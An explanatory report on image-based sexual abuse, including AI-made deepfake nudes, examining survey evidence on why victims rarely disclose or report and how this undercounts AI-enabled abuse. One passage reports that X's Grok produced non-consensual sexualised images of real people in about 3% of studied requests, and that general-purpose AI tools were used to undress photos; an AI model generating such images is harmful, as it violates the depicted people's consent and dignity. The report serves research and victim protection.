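# Why Victims of Image-Based Abuse Do Not Report, and What That Means for Detecting AI-Enabled Abuse

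## What is image-based abuse, and how does a case come to be counted?

Image-based abuse is taking, making or sharing intimate images of a person without their consent, or threatening to share them. The images can be photographs or videos, real or fake. Examples include a man posting a former girlfriend's private video, a landlord hiding a camera in a bathroom, a gang demanding money to keep a nude photo off the internet, and a pupil running a classmate's holiday picture through an app that removes her clothes. Many figures on how common the abuse is rely on victims' reports to platforms, police and helplines, and a case has to pass through several steps before it is counted.

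An older name for sharing such images is "revenge porn". *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025), a study of EU law, sets out the objections to it: the phrase implies that the victim provoked retaliation, and it confuses abuse with pornography that consenting adults make and watch. Most researchers now use the broader concept that the legal scholars McGlynn and Rackley proposed in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2017). The terms still vary, and *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) gives seven names for AI-made images alone. These differ in scope, since "intimate" covers more than "explicit", so two studies of apparently the same abuse may count different images. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means the images themselves, real or faked, of adults who did not consent.

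### The forms of abuse

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. Respondents were asked whether, since they turned 18, anyone had photographed or filmed them nude or in a sexual way without permission, stolen such an image from a device or account, digitally altered a picture to produce one, threatened to share one, or shared one. Threats (14.5%) and photographing or filming (14.2%) were the most common, followed by sharing (12.3%), theft (9.7%) and digital alteration (8.0%). At least one form was reported by 22.6% of respondents, and at least two by 13.9%. Some of that overlap may come from single cases that escalate, as when a man films his partner, threatens to post the video if she leaves, and then posts it.

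Consent to one of these acts does not carry over to the next. Under the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), agreeing to the making of an image, or showing it to someone, does not by itself count as consent to its publication.

*Sextortion* (Ray and Henry, 2024), a review of 24 studies, defines sextortion as threatening to share nude or sexual images to make the victim comply with a demand. The demand may be for money, more images or sexual acts, and an abusive partner may use the threat to stop the victim leaving. The review separates sextortion from "sexting coercion", which is pressure on someone to produce images in the first place, though other researchers count both as sextortion. Sextortion can happen without any image being made public, and AI makes it possible without a real image. *Generative AI (GAI)*, from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes cases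 in which a child refused to send a nude photo and the offender made a fake one to use as blackmail.

In image-based abuse, AI is used mainly to make the images. A synthetic intimate image, or deepfake nude, is a sexual or nude image of a real person made or altered with AI. A nudify tool is an app or service that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the technique from the face-swapping models of the 2010s, which took technical skill and gave uneven results, to apps where anyone can upload a yearbook photo and get an undressed version within minutes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of internet forums, reports that these tools typically run as websites or as bots on the messaging service Telegram, and that users pay with credits. Ding and colleagues also cite press reports that people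 had used general-purpose AI tools, ChatGPT and Gemini, to alter photos of women so that they appeared to be wearing only bikinis.

An abuser used to find a tool, get hold of a photo, produce the fake in private and then post it somewhere. On the social network X, a user can ask the AI system Grok for an edit in a public thread and the image appears in the same thread, so one request covers all four steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok generated an image, and found that roughly 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. The study's wide definition includes swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, which a narrower reading of "intimate" would leave out.

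### Adults, children and consent

For adults, consent decides whether an image is abusive. A video that two partners film and keep to themselves becomes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) when one of them posts it without the other's consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud and coercion.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, real or AI-generated, and it is abusive whether or not the child consented. American law also treats consent differently for adults and minors. Publishing a fake intimate image of an adult is a federal crime if the adult did not consent and the publication causes harm or is meant to. The parallel offence for minors has no consent element, but requires that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone.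 Older federal law uses the term "child pornography", which specialists have dropped. The law's definition, published on the US government site govinfo, covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. It also covers pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part in such conduct.

The difficult cases involve teenagers. The age of sexual consent in Europe is generally between 14 and 16, so two 16-year-olds may legally have sex, but the sexual pictures they send each other can count as CSAM. Rigotti and colleagues argue that CSAM should not come under image-based abuse at all, because CSAM law protects children's development, while the law on adult imagery protects sexual consent. Researchers who survey young people mostly include it. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, use the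 umbrella term for experiences before 18, including sharing sexual images with someone five or more years older, even if the young person did so voluntarily.

The legal objection matters when a prosecutor must choose a charge, but much less when counting victims. A boy may use a nudify tool on photos of two classmates, one aged 17 and the other 18, in the same evening. For either case to be counted, the girl has to find out and tell someone who records such reports, although which office keeps the record often depends on whether she has turned 18.

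### Disclosure, help-seeking and reporting

Disclosure is telling anyone about the abuse, such as a friend, a parent or a helpline. A report is a formal notice to a platform, the police, a hotline or another body that keeps records. Help-seeking is any attempt to get advice, support or the removal of an image, including a search for advice that doesn't involve telling anyone. A call to a helpline that logs its cases is all three.

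Umbach and colleagues sorted victims into three groups. "Reporters" had gone to the police or an online safety agency, or had asked a website or search engine to take the content down. "Only disclosers" had told somebody but had made no formal report, and "non-disclosers" had done neither. Many victims also act in ways that are not recorded in any file; the most common response in the survey was to confront the perpetrator. Mitchell and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about whether the young person had told anyone about the incident. Someone who answered yes may have told only a best friend, so a disclosure rate from such a question is an upper limit on the reporting rate, the share of cases known to the victim that lead to a report.

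The bodies that receive reports differ in whom they serve and what they write down:

- Platform report forms let the person shown, or someone acting for them, ask for an image to come down. Since 19 May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has obliged covered platforms to run such a process and to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission takes complaints about platforms that fail to, as the FTC (2026) announced.
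- Police record an incident as a crime if it fits an offence in their jurisdiction. British law now reaches the making of a fake intimate image of an adult, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds offences of taking intimate images without consent and of supplying nudify tools. The federal American offences described above cover only publication and threats to publish, though some states go further.
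- The Revenge Porn Helpline, which the online-safety charity SWGfL has run since 2015, advises adults in the UK by phone and email and asks sites to remove their images.
- Report Remove is the equivalent for under-18s in the UK. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the counselling service Childline launched it in June 2021, according to IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*. Analysts check the image against the legal threshold and can share its hash, a digital fingerprint, so that companies can block copies.
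- The CyberTipline is the American system for suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC runs it, takes reports from the public and from online companies, and makes them available to law enforcement. Company reports may come from proactive detection, meaning scans for abusive material that do not wait for a report.
- AI companies take abuse reports through web forms, email addresses or buttons beside a model's output. These channels suit someone who is using the product. The person in a fake nude usually is not, and may have no idea which product made it.

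### From a case to a count

A woman can't do anything about a fake nude made of her with a nudify tool until she learns that it exists. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* gives this as part of the reason the Helpline received only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images that year. People often make such images for the approval of their peers, and the woman shown never hears of it, which makes her an unaware victim. The problem is older than AI. Women who contact the Helpline about shared images often mention in passing that they had not known anyone was filming.

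A victim may know what happened and still not regard it as abuse. Young people are often unsure whether their experience qualifies, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Adults can be unsure too. One Dutch woman told Umbach and colleagues that she did not see a problem because the man had kept all the footage to himself. The survey counted her case because its questions described acts and did not depend on her calling them abuse. A helpline would be unlikely to have a record of it.

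The organisation that receives a victim's report decides what to record. The Helpline counted 24,786 "reports" in 2025. Of these, 4,390 were "cases", meaning direct contacts by phone or email, and the other 20,396 were sessions with its website chatbot. The share of women also depends on what is counted. Women made up 43.1% of the direct contacts and men 36.8%, but 98.9% of the images that the Helpline reported for removal showed women. Legal definitions exclude some of the images that people report. In 2025 the Helpline had 39 reports about culturally sensitive images, such as a woman without the hijab she usually wears, that fell outside the UK's legal standard for an intimate image.

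Finally, someone has to mark the record as involving AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a removal request to include only a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that it is not consensual, and contact details, so a platform can comply without learning whether the image is fake. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos submitted to the CyberTipline between January 2023 and December 2025 as AI-generated. The companies that submitted material had marked just over 11,000, although the form has had an option for this since October 2023. Labels can also be too broad. Since 2025, Report Remove has let children say whether they believe an image is faked, which covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 reports of images believed to be faked for 2025, of which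 analysts confirmed 221 as containing illegal material.

These steps combine into one line of arithmetic:

reports = cases × share aware × reporting rate among the aware × share recorded and labelled as AI

Each share applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step. The reporting rate covers two steps, recognizing the abuse and reporting it, since a victim who does not see the act as abuse will rarely report it. The formula also assumes that each case is reported once and that none is falsely labeled as AI. A woman who reports to three platforms and the police can add four to the totals, and a photo edited without AI can add one if it is mislabeled.

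Take an invented example with 10,000 cases in a year. Victims learn of 30% of them, report 30% of those they know about, and the receiving bodies record and label half of the reports as AI. The count is 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 450. Other combinations arrive at the same number:

| True cases | Share aware | Reporting rate among the aware | Share recorded and labelled as AI | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
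| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 450 |
| 2,500 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 450 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 450 |

The true totals in the table differ by a factor of a hundred, and the figure of 450 is equally consistent with every row. Correcting only for victims who knew but did not report does not recover the true total. The underreporting multiplier is one divided by the reporting rate, so in the 10,000-case row it is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Applying it to 450 reports gives only 1,500 cases, because it leaves out the victims who never knew and the reports that nobody labelled.

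Trends have the same weakness. If the 10,000 cases and the victims' behaviour do not change, but a new tick-box raises the labelled share from 0.5 to 0.8, the count of AI abuse cases rises 60%, from 450 to 720.

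## How many victims tell anyone, and how soon?

In the largest multi-country survey, 31% of adult victims of image-based abuse said they had told nobody. Young American adults recalling abuse from before they turned 18 had told nobody about 61% of the incidents. Few victims go to the police. Most figures for police reporting are between 5% and 18%, although a British survey of people depicted in sexual deepfakes found 51%.

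These figures come from surveys, which reach people whom no helpline or police force has on file but still miss unaware victims.

### How many tell nobody

The polling company YouGov surveyed at least 1,600 adults from its panels in each of ten countries for Umbach and colleagues: the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. It set quotas by age, gender and region so that each sample resembled the country's population. The combined figures weight each country by population, so the United States and Mexico count the most. The 3,189 respondents who had been subjected to at least one form of the abuse since turning 18 answered follow-up questions about the experience that had affected them most, including which actions on a list they had taken.

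By their own account, 38.8% had made a formal report, 14.3% had told someone without reporting, and 30.9% had done neither. The other 15.9% chose "prefer not to say" for every question about telling or reporting. How this last group is counted matters more than sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for formal reporting runs from 36.2% to 41.6%, about five points wide, while counting this group could raise the rate by up to 16 points.

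| What the victim did | Published share | Share if non-answers are left out | Share if every non-answer belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported formally | 38.8% | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| Told someone, made no report | 14.3% | 17.0% | 30.2% |
| Told no one | 30.9% | 36.8% | 46.8% |

The published figures are the lowest possible for each group because they assume that nobody who declined to answer belonged to it. Excluding these people instead assumes that they divided in the same proportions as those who answered. That may overstate disclosure, since someone who won't say what she did, even in an anonymous questionnaire, may well have told nobody else. People also decline for other reasons, such as an ongoing court case, and the survey cannot distinguish between these reasons. Umbach and colleagues also state that 61.2% of victims did not formally report, but this counts everyone who declined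 to answer as a non-reporter. Among those who answered, the share is 53.8%. The underreporting multiplier is 2.6 if none of the people who declined to answer had reported, and 1.8 if all of them had.

Missing answers hardly affect the result of the survey of young people by Mitchell and colleagues. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 28 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram between June 2023 and April 2024, and kept 6,204 responses after removing duplicates, suspected fraud and unfinished questionnaires. Of the respondents, 2,854 had experienced image-based abuse before they were 18, and they described 4,205 incidents. They answered the disclosure question for 4,149 incidents, and had told no one about 2,522 of those, or 60.8%. The share for all 4,205 incidents would be 60.0% if they had told someone about each of the other 56, and 61.3% if they had told no one about any of them.

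The 60.8% is the share of incidents that victims did not disclose, and some people described more than one incident. The 2,522 undisclosed incidents came from 1,551 people, or 54% of the victims in the sample. Some of them may have told someone about a different incident, so at most about 54% of victims had never told anyone about any incident.

The evidence on AI-made images rests on far fewer victims. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 online in September and October 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Only 82 said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Thorn reports that 84% of these victims "sought support", but this includes blocking the offender, which a victim can do without telling anyone. The share who had told someone offline, such as a parent, a friend, a school or the police, was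 57%. With 82 victims, sampling error alone is about 11 points in either direction for that figure.

Earlier surveys vary more widely. In one study of sextortion that Ray and Henry review, about one victim in three had told nobody. Umbach and colleagues cite an Italian survey of young adults in which 43.9% of victims had not spoken to anyone about what had happened, and an American survey of adults in which 73% had not turned to anyone for help. The American question is narrower, because a woman can tell her sister what happened without turning to her for help.

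### How many go to the police or a platform

The 38.8% who reported formally in the ten-country survey include people who only filled in a web form to have an image removed, as well as people who gave a statement at a police station. The figure is therefore an upper limit for police reporting.

Reporting rates are mostly much lower in studies that count the police separately from other bodies. Ray and Henry list three sextortion studies in which 13%, 17% and 18% of victims went to the police. Reporting to websites and apps varied more, from 5% of boys and 7% of girls in one study to 18% in a second and 45% in a third. *Childhood image-based sexual abuse* (Mitchell, Colburn and colleagues, 2026) used the same American survey of 18- to 28-year-olds and found that the police knew of 5.2% of the incidents. Parents or schools may have reported some of these, so the share that the young people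 reported themselves could be smaller.

The rate of reporting to the police was by far the highest in the British survey. Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, questioned 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025 for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025, *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*). According to Paul, a reporter for the broadcaster LBC, 7% of respondents had appeared in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and 51% of those had reported it to the police.

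The 51% who went to the police were 52 people, according to Crest's response to a consultation by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Crest also counted 62 people who had contacted a support service or helpline and 62 who had contacted the platform. These counts and their percentages imply about 102 victims, but 7% of 1,700 is 119. Some victims may have skipped the follow-up questions, or the 7% may be a weighted figure. If 17 victims skipped the questions, the share who went to the police could be anywhere from 44% (if none of them went) to 58% (if all of them did). Even if nobody skipped them, a sample of 102 has a sampling error of about ten points in either direction.

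Careless answers can also distort a survey about a rare experience. Suppose that one respondent in fifty, or 34 people, had ticked yes to everything without reading. They would make up a third of the 102 apparent victims, and all of them would be counted as having gone to the police. Only 18 of the other 68, or 26%, would have done so, which means the careless answers would have roughly doubled the reporting rate. There is no evidence that this happened in the Crest survey. However, Crest warns that its results should not be generalised to the wider population, and the 51% needs checking against police records before anyone uses it to correct a count.

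### Whom victims tell

Young people who tell anyone mostly tell their friends. In the American survey of abuse before 18, respondents had disclosed 39.2% of incidents. They had told an informal confidant, such as a friend they knew in person, a relative or a partner, about 37.9% of incidents, and a formal one, such as a teacher or a mental health professional, about 11.3%. They had told both kinds of confidant about 10.0% of incidents, so only 1.3% had been disclosed to a formal confidant alone. The figures don't show whom they told first.

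Young people disclosed 39 of every 100 incidents to someone and 11 to a professional, and the police knew of 5. The study's "formal" category is broader than reports to police, platforms or hotlines because it includes telling a therapist, who may keep notes but sends nothing to a national count.

Sextortion victims follow a similar pattern. Among those in one reviewed survey who had told someone, 55% had told a friend over 18, 35% a friend under 18, 37% a parent and 17% another adult relative. In the same survey, 21% had reported to the website or app and 16% to the police. These last two percentages may also be shares of those who had told someone. If so, only about 11% of all victims in the survey had reported to the police, since about one in three had told nobody.

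In the Thorn survey, 62% of the young people who had not experienced deepfake abuse thought they would tell a parent or trusted adult, but only 34% of the victims had done so. Among those aged 13 to 17, the figures were 72% and 48%, so the rate for victims aged 18 to 20 must have been below 34%. Victims were also less likely to report the abuse than non-victims had predicted for themselves, by 32 percentage points for the police and 22 points for the platform. They were more likely than non-victims had predicted to ignore the image, by 12 points, or to confide in friends online, by 8 points.

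The gap between 62% and 34% is too large for sampling error to explain, since the error on the victims' figure is about ten points. But the survey compared two different groups of people, so the gap doesn't measure how far individuals fall short of their own intentions. Victims may have differed from non-victims before the abuse, for instance in how well they got on with their parents. The non-victims may also have pictured a worse case than most victims face, or given the answer that sounded right. Following the same people from before the abuse until after it would show how often they act as they said they would, but would require a very large sample. For estimating how many victims come forward, polls that ask the public what they would do are a poor substitute for the 34% figure.

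Respondents in the American survey of childhood abuse were also more likely to have told someone, particularly a professional, if the offender meant to harm them, several people were responsible, or the abuse happened repeatedly. The cases that reach teachers, therapists and the police are therefore worse on average than those victims keep to themselves.

The American survey found that gay, bisexual and transgender young people were more likely than others to tell someone, especially a professional or a romantic partner, but less likely to tell their family. But in the Italian survey, sexual minority victims were more likely to have told nobody. Both findings may be right, because the American survey covered several kinds of abuse in childhood, while the Italian one covered young adults and only the sharing of images.

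### Why the rates differ

The surveys disagree partly because groups of victims differ, and partly because of how researchers found respondents and asked questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Unit | Told nobody | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults in 10 countries, 2023 | 3,189 people, most significant experience since 18 | 30.9% | Not separated from other reports |
| Mitchell and colleagues | US adults aged 18–28, 2023–24 | 4,149 incidents before 18 | 60.8% | 5.2% known to police |
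| Thorn | US, aged 13–20, 2024 | 82 people with deepfake nudes | 43% told nobody offline | No rate given here |
| Crest Advisory | England and Wales, 16 and over, 2025 | About 102 people in sexual deepfakes | No rate given here | 51% |

The first difference is in recruitment. Mitchell and colleagues wanted as many victims as possible, so they screened volunteers by asking whether they had ever sent a sexual image or been asked for one, and adjusted the entry criteria as they went. As a result, a high share of their sample had sent an image themselves. These people may be slower to tell anyone, since many fear being blamed for sending it. YouGov drew its respondents from standing panels and told them the topic at the start. Between 71% and 89% of those who qualified in each country finished the survey. Those who dropped out may have included victims who did not want to think about the topic.

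The surveys also count different things as abuse. The American survey of childhood abuse includes young people who willingly sent sexual images to someone much older, or who sold them for money or drugs. A 16-year-old who did either might see nothing to disclose, or might expect to get into trouble for telling someone. Umbach and colleagues worded their questions neutrally, so their survey included people who were barely affected. Of the victims they surveyed, 61.4% named at least one harm. Some of the others said they hadn't cared, which would give them little reason to tell anyone.

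The surveys also differ in whether they count people or incidents. Umbach and colleagues asked each victim about the experience that had affected them most, whereas Mitchell and colleagues collected several incidents from some respondents. Because young people disclose severe incidents more often, asking only about the most significant experience probably produces a higher disclosure rate than asking about every experience. If the same holds for adults, 38.8% overstates the share of all cases that lead to a report, and a multiplier of 2.6 is too small.

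Age probably also explains part of the gap. A 15-year-old depends on her parents for her phone and her freedom to go out, and she may need their help to complain to a school or the police. An adult can fill in a platform's reporting form without anyone at home finding out. The surveys cannot isolate this effect because no two of them used the same question for children and adults.

Umbach and colleagues asked about any abuse since the age of 18, so a 60-year-old respondent could describe something that happened decades earlier. Some victims said they took no action because the abuse happened long ago, when there were fewer places to get help. The reporting rate for recent cases could therefore be higher than the lifetime average.

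### How long victims wait

The surveys are better at showing whether victims told someone than when. A victim who answered yes to Mitchell and colleagues' question, or ticked "told a friend or family member", may have told someone the same evening or ten years later. She can be delayed because she doesn't yet know about the image, because she is still working out what happened to her, or because she understands what happened but is deciding whom to trust.

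Schmidt, Varese and Bucci (2023), in *Understanding the prolonged impact of online sexual abuse occurring in childhood*, interviewed eight women in the UK aged 18 to 28 who had experienced online sexual abuse before they were 18. They recruited the women through health services, charities, university bulletins and social media. Some of the women knew that someone had taken sexual images of them but discovered only years later that the images were online. Others learned from friends or relatives who had come across the pictures. One woman said that as she grew older, she began to suspect that her images might be online and to worry about who had seen them.

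Victims could take as long to recognise the abuse as to discover the images. Six of the eight said that how they understood the experience had affected whether they could talk about it. Women groomed online by an adult often did not see the relationship as abusive until years after it ended. One recognised the abuse only at about 19 or 20, when she watched a documentary about a girl with a similar experience. Several had been in therapy but had not mentioned the online abuse because, without physical contact, it did not seem serious enough.

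Once they began to talk, most disclosed the abuse gradually. Some raised the subject indirectly, by asking a friend whether the relationship they had been in was normal. Some chose a friend who they suspected had been through the same thing, and many found it easier to be open with a romantic partner than with their family. *Why They Speak Up (or Don’t)*, a study of adolescents whom adults had groomed online, also describes disclosure as a process in which a victim may tell, hold back or later take back what she said. A yes-or-no question can't capture that process, since a girl who told a friend half the story and then denied it could honestly answer either way.

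The eight interviews show that some victims wait years to tell anyone, but not how common such delays are or how long they typically last. The interviews took place between one and twenty years after the abuse or the contact with the offender ended, but that is the time to the interview, not to the first disclosure. Some women could not remember how old they were when the abuse began. Everyone in the study had told at least a researcher, so the people who wait longest are missing from it.

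The longest delays in the literature are for child sexual abuse in general. According to the Australian guide *Understanding and responding to adults' disclosure of child sexual abuse*, some people, especially men, take decades to disclose, and some never do. Much of the research on these delays concerns abuse involving physical contact, and it is uncertain how far the timing applies to images. Unlike a child who experienced contact abuse, even one who could not yet name it, a person in a secretly filmed video or a deepfake nude may have no memory of the abuse, and cannot decide whether to tell anyone until they learn of it.

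Other features of image-based abuse could shorten the delay. A sextortionist who wants money by the end of the day forces a quick decision, and the victim may tell a parent to get help paying or refusing. Mitchell and colleagues point out that images spreading through a school can also reveal the abuse without the victim choosing to tell anyone. Studies cited by Schmidt and colleagues found that police investigations, not victims, had uncovered many cases of online child sexual abuse.

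Because some victims delay telling anyone, the share who have told someone depends partly on when they are surveyed. Suppose that, of 1,000 teenage victims who all know about their images, 200 tell someone within a month, another 100 within the first year and another 100 over the following ten years, while 600 never do. A survey would find that 20% had told someone after one month, 30% after one year and 40% after eleven years. Mitchell and colleagues' respondents were looking back over anything from a few months to more than ten years, so their figure of 39.2% combines early and late disclosures. Thorn's respondents were still in their teens or just out of them, and some who had told no one by autumn 2024 may have told someone since.

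Late disclosure also puts cases in the wrong year. If a 25-year-old woman first calls a helpline in 2026 about pictures from when she was 15, the helpline counts her case in 2026, and no record for 2016 includes it.

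## Why do victims stay silent?

Victims who tell nobody mostly say that they were embarrassed, feared trouble at home or thought they could handle it alone. Many doubted that anyone could help. Others saw little harm in what had happened, and their silence matters less when measuring harm than the silence of victims who were afraid.

The most detailed figures come from the American survey by Mitchell and colleagues. Respondents could tick any of nine reasons for each of the 2,522 incidents they had kept to themselves. They ticked an average of 3.3 per incident, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The column headings give the number of incidents.

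| Reason for telling nobody | All (2,522) | Image taken or made without consent (153) | Image shared without consent (277) | Threat to share (206) | Pressure to produce an image (1,080) | Own image sent to someone 5+ years older (652) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with family | 53.9% | 53.6% | 64.3% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| Embarrassment | 52.9% | 60.1% | 68.6% | 54.4% | 54.3% | 43.7% |
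| Could handle it alone | 45.2% | 43.1% | 42.2% | 52.4% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Losing phone or other technology | 41.9% | 27.5% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| No one could help | 38.7% | 54.9% | 51.6% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 23.9% |
| No big deal | 36.9% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 19.9% | 38.1% | 52.3% |
| Didn't think to tell anyone | 23.8% | 25.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 24.9% | 27.0% |
| Trouble with the police | 20.1% | 22.2% | 25.3% | 27.2% | 17.2% | 21.3% |
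| Offender would find out | 16.5% | 28.1% | 20.6% | 29.1% | 17.0% | 8.7% |

Two types of incident, pressure to produce an image and images sent to someone older, make up 69% of the total, so they largely determine the overall percentages. The table omits 112 incidents in which someone forced or threatened the young person into producing an image and 42 in which the young person exchanged images for money or goods.

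Mitchell and colleagues also ran a regression for each reason to estimate how it relates to each feature of the incident or the person, after allowing for the other features. The results are odds ratios. If 40% of boys cite a reason, an odds ratio of 1.5 for girls means that about 50% of girls cite it, and a ratio of 2.29 means about 60%. A dash marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

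| Compared with other undisclosed incidents | Offender finding out | Embarrassment | Trouble with family | Trouble with police | Losing phone | No one could help | No big deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim female at birth | 1.61 | 1.60 | 2.29 | – | 1.74 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| Victim in a gender minority | 1.42 | – | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.30 | – | – |
| Victim in a sexual minority | – | – | – | – | 1.33 | – | – |
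| Each further type of childhood victimisation | 1.08 | – | 1.06 | – | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Two or more people responsible | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.45 | – | 1.97 | 0.71 |
| Offender meant to harm | 1.60 | – | 1.32 | 1.33 | – | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Lasted a month or longer | – | – | 1.50 | 1.28 | – | – | – |
| Happened four or more times | 1.32 | – | 1.25 | – | 1.35 | – | – |

### Trouble at home and with the police

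A teenager who tells her parents about a leaked picture may also have to tell them that she took it and has a boyfriend they didn't know about. Her parents may be best placed to help her, but they can also punish her. Girls were much more likely than boys to cite this fear. It was also more common when the abuse had gone on for a month or longer, perhaps because a victim who speaks up late also has to explain the delay.

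Fear of losing the phone depended on who the offender was. The odds of this fear were 1.53 times as high when the offender was a stranger, but 0.63 times as high when it was a dating partner and 0.52 times as high when it was a friend who was also a minor. Parents who learn that a stranger reached their child through an app may well take the phone away, but this does little to protect the child from a classmate.

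Some parents do react badly. Pijlman, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2025), in *I Did Not Want to Make a Bigger Deal Out of It*, surveyed 163 Dutch victims aged 12 to 25 and interviewed six young women. In a factsheet on the study, the Dutch crime research institute NSCR (2024) quotes a 21-year-old whose parents had told her from the start that it was her own fault. For some victims the family is dangerous. An NSCR review of 81 studies lists fear of honour-based violence and of revenge by the offender among the barriers.

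A minor who takes and sends a naked picture of herself may have broken CSAM laws, so going to the police can feel like confessing. Respondents were more likely to cite this fear when the image was sexually explicit (1.38) and when their friends commonly shared sexual pictures (1.19 for each point on a scale of peer behaviour).

### Embarrassment and self-blame

Embarrassment was the most common reason for staying silent in an Italian survey of young adults that Umbach and colleagues cite, and they also name it as a cause in their own ten-country survey. Telling someone can repeat part of the harm, because the listener learns that the image exists and may look for it. One Danish woman in the ten-country survey dealt with the matter privately because she didn't want other people to see the image.

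Mclocklin, Kellezi and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure Decisions and Help-Seeking Experiences*, interviewed 31 adults in the UK between July 2021 and January 2023. Someone had shared a nude or sexual image of each of them without consent, and six had told nobody. One of the six, called Amanda in the paper, still does not know whether any of her friends or family saw the photos, because she can't ask without revealing that the photos exist. Interviewees mostly expected others to think they were promiscuous or had been stupid to trust the offender.

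People who first shared an image willingly can also blame themselves. One woman, Joanna, remembered thinking, "If I didn't want it to happen, then I shouldn't have sent it." She was an adult at the time, but she traced the idea to her school lessons on sexting. Another interviewee recalled that these lessons focused on girls sending pictures and not on boys passing them on. Such lessons aim to stop under-18s from making illegal images, but former pupils may still judge themselves by them as adults, when sending a picture to a partner is legal.

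Shame can keep victims silent even when they have a good relationship with their family. *Sextortion Is Common, but Victims Receive Little Support* (Pijlman, 2026) quotes a 28-year-old Dutch woman who could always count on her family and friends but did not dare tell them about a photo she had taken and shared.

Sending an image willingly does not always cause shame, however. Young Americans who had sent one to someone at least five years older were the least embarrassed of the five groups in the first table, and those whose image someone had passed on were the most embarrassed. Embarrassment seems to depend on whether other people have seen the image, or might. The explicitness of the image made no measurable difference. Mitchell and colleagues write that explicitness and embarrassment are linked, but the odds ratio in their regression is 1.04.

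Shame also makes people avoid procedures that would attach their name to the image. Some of the British interviewees did not want to upload the identity documents that websites asked for before removing a picture. The law at the time did not guarantee anonymity to victims who went to the police. When the interviewer explained this, some interviewees said they would not have reported the abuse even if they had known it was a crime.

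### Doubt that anyone could help

In more than half of the incidents in which someone had secretly taken, faked or passed on an image, respondents in the American survey thought that nobody could help. A victim can't get a file back once others have copied it, and the odds of giving this reason were nearly twice as high when two or more people were responsible.

Earlier victimisation was also linked to silence. Mitchell and colleagues counted eight other kinds of childhood harm, from neglect to name-calling by other children. Each additional kind was associated with about 10% higher odds of staying silent, so a respondent who had suffered five more kinds than another had odds about 1.6 times as high. They suggest that such experiences, or earlier attempts to tell someone, may teach young people that telling does not help, but the survey did not ask about earlier attempts.

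Many of the British interviewees were unsure whether anyone had broken the law or where they could get help. One man, Matthew, said he would have gone straight to the police if he had known about the law. Many had never heard of the Revenge Porn Helpline, and when the interviewer described it, several said the name would have put them off. Ryan, whose images had circulated without ill will, worried that the staff would tell him it wasn't revenge porn. In the ten-country survey, a Dutch woman thought she had no grounds to act: "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything."

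General services are much better known than specialist ones. Of the 83 Dutch sextortion victims Pijlman surveyed, 8.6% had not heard of the national victim support organisation, 48.1% had not heard of the Centre for Sexual Violence, and 79.0% had not heard of Offlimits, which specialises in online abuse, according to the Dutch summary of the study.

Not knowing where to go probably does more to explain why victims who have told a friend make no formal report. Mitchell and colleagues asked only respondents who had told nobody for their reasons, so their percentages do not cover this group. Practical obstacles also contribute. Pijlman and colleagues' respondents mentioned the cost of help and long waiting lists for mental health care, and one 17-year-old wanted help less the longer she waited.

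### Threats and partners

In sextortion, the offender can publish the image to punish the victim for telling someone. In 29.1% of undisclosed incidents involving a threat to share, respondents feared that the offender would find out, compared with 8.7% of undisclosed incidents in which they had sent an image to someone older.

Even in the threat cases, more respondents cited embarrassment or trouble with their family than fear of the offender. The blackmailer threatens to embarrass the victim in front of particular people, and telling one of them brings on part of that embarrassment immediately. Paying, or sending another picture, seems to postpone it. A girl who tells her parents takes away the offender's power to tell them, but he can still send the picture to everyone at her school. About half of those who kept such a threat secret also thought they could handle it alone.

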